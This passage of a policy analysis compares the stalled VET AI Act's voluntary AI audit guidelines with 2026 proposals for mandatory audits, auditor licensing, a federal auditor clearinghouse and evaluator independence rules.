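### The lapse and the second attempt

After the markup, Senator Hickenlooper said that without sensible guardrails or standards "it's the Wild West out there." His office announced in *Hickenlooper AI Bill & Six Other Hick Bills Pass Senate Committee* (2024) that all seven bills would head to the Senate floor. Axios expected the Senate to be ready to act on the AI bills when it returned in September. But Tony Samp, who led AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper, told Axios that compromise was more likely in November and December, after the election.

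Another law firm, Mintz, was more pessimistic. Its *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) rated the chance of passage that year as very slim because the committee had acted just before the August recess in an election year. Mintz thought Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, might attach AI provisions to bills that Congress had to pass anyway. A government funding bill was due by the end of September and a defense policy bill by the end of December.

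The VET bill did not become law by either route. Cantwell formally reported it on December 18, four and a half months after the vote, and it became number 727 on the Senate's calendar. It lapsed in early January 2025 without a floor vote.

Hickenlooper and Capito introduced it again, with the committee's changes, as S. 2615 on July 31, 2025, exactly a year after the markup. (MeriTalk dated the reintroduction to August 1, but the official record has the earlier date.)

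Republicans had won control of the Senate by then, and Cruz had become chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee. In the committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, he proposed a "light-touch" strategy for AI. His first bill under that strategy, the SANDBOX Act, was meant to simplify regulation for AI developers.

Senators Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, signed on to the VET AI Act on February 26, 2026, according to GovInfo. The bill now has two Democratic and two Republican backers. Young had worked with Cantwell on the bill that Cruz fought hardest in 2024, and he was the only Republican to vote against Cruz's amendment on international agreements.

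LegiScan still shows no action on S. 2615 since its introduction. The committee approved the first version seven days after it was introduced, while S. 2615 had gone almost seven months without a markup by late February 2026, when GovInfo last updated its record. As chairman, Cruz has a large say in which bills the committee considers, but the official record doesn't include a reason for the delay.

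The record also shows no committee report, cost estimate or companion bill in the House. The Senate could pass S. 2615 without a companion, but the House would then be starting work on the text for the first time.

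## How the bill's voluntary audits compare with the proposals of 2026

In June 2026, while the VET AI Act was pending in the Senate Commerce Committee, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require outside audits of the largest AI developers. By the end of October, OpenAI had backed mandatory audits, a bill from Anthropic had leaked, and the Federation of American Scientists, which had endorsed the VET bill in 2024, had proposed a federal clearinghouse for AI auditors.

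These proposals differ from the VET bill, and from each other, on whether companies may refuse an audit, who decides whether an auditor is competent, and who picks and pays the auditor.

### Whether companies may refuse an audit

Under the VET bill, any company could ignore NIST's guidelines. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, would make audits mandatory for large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Within a year of enactment, and every six months after that, each would have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor with a government license. The IVO would check whether the developer follows its own published safety framework and whether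 that framework is good enough.

| | VET AI Act (S. 2615) | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Almost any AI system | Models above the computing threshold |
| Main concerns | Privacy, harm to individuals, data quality, documentation, governance | Catastrophic risk |
| Auditor's access | NIST would specify a voluntary minimum | Unredacted records, staff and systems on request |
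| Who receives the report | The company decides | CAISI, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Penalties for companies | None | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Money authorized | None | $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029 |

A developer that refused its auditor access for 30 days could owe as much as $30 million. The listed penalties do not cover a developer that grants access but rejects the auditor's recommendations. That developer would have to describe the corrective actions it had taken, "if any." The draft would let CAISI's director write rules specifying when corrections are mandatory.

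The draft is also much narrower than the VET bill. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to cause this harm by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. This definition excludes a program that unfairly ranks job applicants, which the VET guidelines would cover.

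Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the audit provisions on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader draft. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), an under secretary of commerce would now license the IVOs, and only "very large" developers would have to retain one. The thresholds for "very large" are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, according to PolicyRisk, a legislative summary site. A lower tier of "large" developers would undergo annual independent audits, according to BillTrack50, another such site.

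Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that one sponsor, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a markup in September and new language on containing AI models. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action beyond the bill's referral to two House committees.

State laws in California and New York are closer to disclosure rules than to compulsory audits. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they approach using third parties to assess catastrophic risk. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a new model, but they do not have to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes much the same approach. The June draft contains similar disclosure duties and adds the audits. It would also stop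 states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. A safety group still objected that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The case for writing standards before requiring audits is that mandatory audits may certify little if auditors have no agreed method. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology says it appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior meaningfully. A company can therefore comply with an audit law without making a noticeable difference to the people the law was meant to protect.

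The House draft would give auditors the harder task of judging whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Suppose one auditor values a model's benefits at $300 million a year and sees a 1% yearly chance that it will help someone cause a $10 billion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so the model passes. If a second auditor puts the chance at 5%, the expected loss is $500 million and the model fails. The Center for Democracy and Technology reports little agreement about the key risks of AI or how they might arise, so neither auditor could easily prove the other wrong.

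Similarly, NTIA argued in its 2024 report that evaluations presented as audits need criteria for both the audit and the auditor. Defined standards also make findings easier to act on. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), an assessment against such standards can persuade a company to reduce a risk voluntarily, lead to a required correction or determine whether a product may enter the market.

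Some of this work is going ahead without the VET bill. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and in January 2026 NIST released draft practices for running automated benchmark tests on language models. The draft practices could help an auditor check a developer's test scores, but they don't cover how to review a company's governance or what would make an auditor independent, both of which the VET guidelines would cover.

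The main objection to optional audits is that companies expecting bad results have the most reason to decline them. A customer who sees no audit cannot tell whether the company is hiding a problem or saving money. The bill's guidelines would improve the audits that companies choose to have, but they would not affect a careless developer whose customers never ask for an audit.

Several leading AI companies have pledged to do more than the VET bill would recommend. In September 2026 their heads committed to hosting outside evaluators with employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that such assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. These pledges weaken the argument that no company would accept an audit unless the law required it, but they come from prominent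 companies already under public pressure. As the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests, an evaluator can also work inside a company and still produce nothing useful.

OpenAI went further that month when a top executive endorsed mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Senator Cruz had warned in 2024 that big AI companies applaud rules that burden smaller competitors. His warning is harder to apply to the FRONTIER Act, because its heaviest duties fall on the biggest companies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, as saying it covers only a "handful of companies."

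Standards and audits could also develop together. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, wants evaluation science, best practice and tools to advance in parallel with longer-term standards. For the largest developers, this seems more sensible than waiting for a complete set of guidelines, because the possible harm is large and they can afford the audits. Compulsory audits are harder to justify for the thousands of ordinary AI products that neither House text covers. For those products, voluntary guidelines would at least give a hospital or a bank something specific to ask its supplier for.

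### Who decides that an auditor is competent

The VET bill would leave the question of evaluators' competence to an advisory committee, and the Commerce Secretary could decline to follow the committee's recommendations. Until someone acted on them, evaluators would in effect judge their own competence.

The June House draft would require every IVO to get a license from CAISI's director. An applicant would submit a plan describing the benchmarks and methods it would use, how it would verify that a developer had corrected a fault, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The director could grant the license only after finding every element of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The director would have to revoke the license if the plan proved misleading, if new technology made the methods obsolete, or if models the IVO had verified failed to meet the required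 level of risk reduction.

To address missing standards, the VET bill would have NIST write one set of guidelines for everyone, while the draft would let each auditor propose methods for the government to approve, subject to minimum requirements. Under the draft, auditors could compete to find better tests, but developers could also look for the approved auditor with the easiest ones. Hickenlooper raised a similar concern in 2024 when he warned about companies shopping for a superficial check.

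Licensing would not solve the technical problem either, because the director would have to decide which methods are adequate before experts agree on them. The timetable is also tight. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to establish CAISI in law and another three months to appoint its director. That would leave about seven months to write regulations, take public comments and license enough IVOs before the first developers had to retain one. If the draft and the VET bill became law on the same day, NIST's audit guidelines and the first mandatory audits would be due at the same time. The VET committee's advice on qualifications could arrive almost 15 months later. The draft's audit requirement would then have less than a year left, because it expires three years after enactment unless Congress renews it.

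The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026 would also authorize CAISI in law. The VET bill would not.

The draft would protect licensed auditors from most lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had reviewed. Injured people and the families of those who died could sue only over willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Financial auditors, by contrast, can be liable for false assurance, as NTIA noted. Immunity might attract firms to a field where one disaster could bankrupt them, but it would also remove a reason to be careful, so the threat of losing their license would have to provide much of that incentive.

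Anthropic's bill, which leaked in October 2026, would not require evaluators to hold a license. A reasonable argument for this is that university groups and small specialist firms could start work sooner, and a slow or hostile agency could not keep them out. But without licensing, there would have to be some other way to tell good auditors from bad ones.

A White House accord of September 29, 2026, calls on AI developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and might gain business from stricter qualifications, but the gap she describes is real. The VET bill's guidelines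 and committee would address much of it.

Desai also explains why one general qualification might not be enough. An audit of a large AI developer needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers might exploit them, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance and internal controls. Private bodies have begun to combine these skills. The accountants' association AICPA and the certifier AIUC now offer a joint service that pairs a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. If such services spread, the VET committee might spend its year studying qualifications already established in the market.

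### Who picks and pays the auditor

The VET bill does not specify who should choose the auditor or pay for the audit, so the company under review would normally do both. The June House draft adds licensing rules but would still let a large developer choose among the licensed IVOs. The developer "shall retain" an IVO, and nothing in the draft assigns one to it.

The draft has stricter requirements for auditors than the VET bill does. IVOs would have to report their sources of funding and check their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. They would also have to be independent of the whole AI industry, while the VET bill's financial test concerns only the developer or deployer being audited. An IVO whose only work was auditing five frontier developers would get all its fees from the industry it had to be independent of, so CAISI's director would have to decide which kinds of industry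 money are acceptable.

In a proposal dated September 28, 2026, the Federation of American Scientists calls for a federal body, the Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse, to assign auditors instead of letting companies choose their own. The clearinghouse would also accredit auditors against minimum standards and oversee them. Companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the system, but they could no longer reward a lenient auditor with another contract or replace a strict one.

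The federation compares this with car crash tests and with toys, which parents would not buy on the manufacturer's word alone. It also gives a legal reason for using private auditors under federal oversight instead of having an agency test the models. In its view, the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter* decisions have put new constraints on the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But a federal clearinghouse might face the same political pressure when it accredits and assigns auditors.

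The opt-in fee is another weak point because the developers with the most to hide can decline to join, just as they could ignore the VET guidelines. A mandate like the FRONTIER Act's would fix that, and the clearinghouse would fix the FRONTIER Act's reliance on auditors that developers choose. The two proposals would work better together than either would alone, but the combination would be much further from the light regulation that won Capito's support for the VET bill.

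Other reformers would leave the choice with the company and set stricter financial rules. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, says evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, do other significant business with them or accept payment that depends on the findings. More than 100 people signed it. These conditions are more specific than the VET bill's phrase "financial independence." The evaluator in the hiring example could fail them if its other work for the developer it was auditing was significant.

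Even specific rules can fail to cover subtler pressures on evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes the forum's longer set of operating conditions for overlooking recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that the conditions cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. In his invented example, an evaluator receives a lucrative job offer from the company during the evaluation and worries that he will lose the job and future access if he criticizes the company.

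The VET bill's employment test has a similar gap because it ignores anyone about to move from one organization to the other. A clearinghouse would reduce the worry about repeat work, but a developer could still hire its auditor the following month unless the accreditation rules imposed a waiting period.

### Three ways an audit scheme can fail

The Center for Democracy and Technology warned in September 2026 that a poorly designed audit system could overlook the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Of these three dangers, the VET bill does best at avoiding neglect of the harms that affect people most. NIST would have to address privacy and harm to individuals, and its guidelines would apply to AI systems that decide who gets a job interview or a loan. The House texts focus on disasters and would leave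 most of those harms to other laws.

The bill only partly addresses the most consequential risks. An evaluator could look for serious vulnerabilities in a frontier model, but catastrophic risk is not among the five subjects that NIST must cover, and the bill does not specifically mention the dangers of models that developers use internally before release. The June draft would require large developers to explain how they manage those dangers, and an IVO would then assess the explanation.

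The bill is weakest at stopping companies from using audits as a shield. A developer could choose a friendly auditor and, as in the hiring example, advertise one flattering result while keeping the full report secret. The House draft would also keep most findings from the public, because it exempts audit reports from the Freedom of Information Act and has CAISI publish only summaries of findings across companies. The government would at least see the full reports, including any limits a developer placed on the auditor's access.
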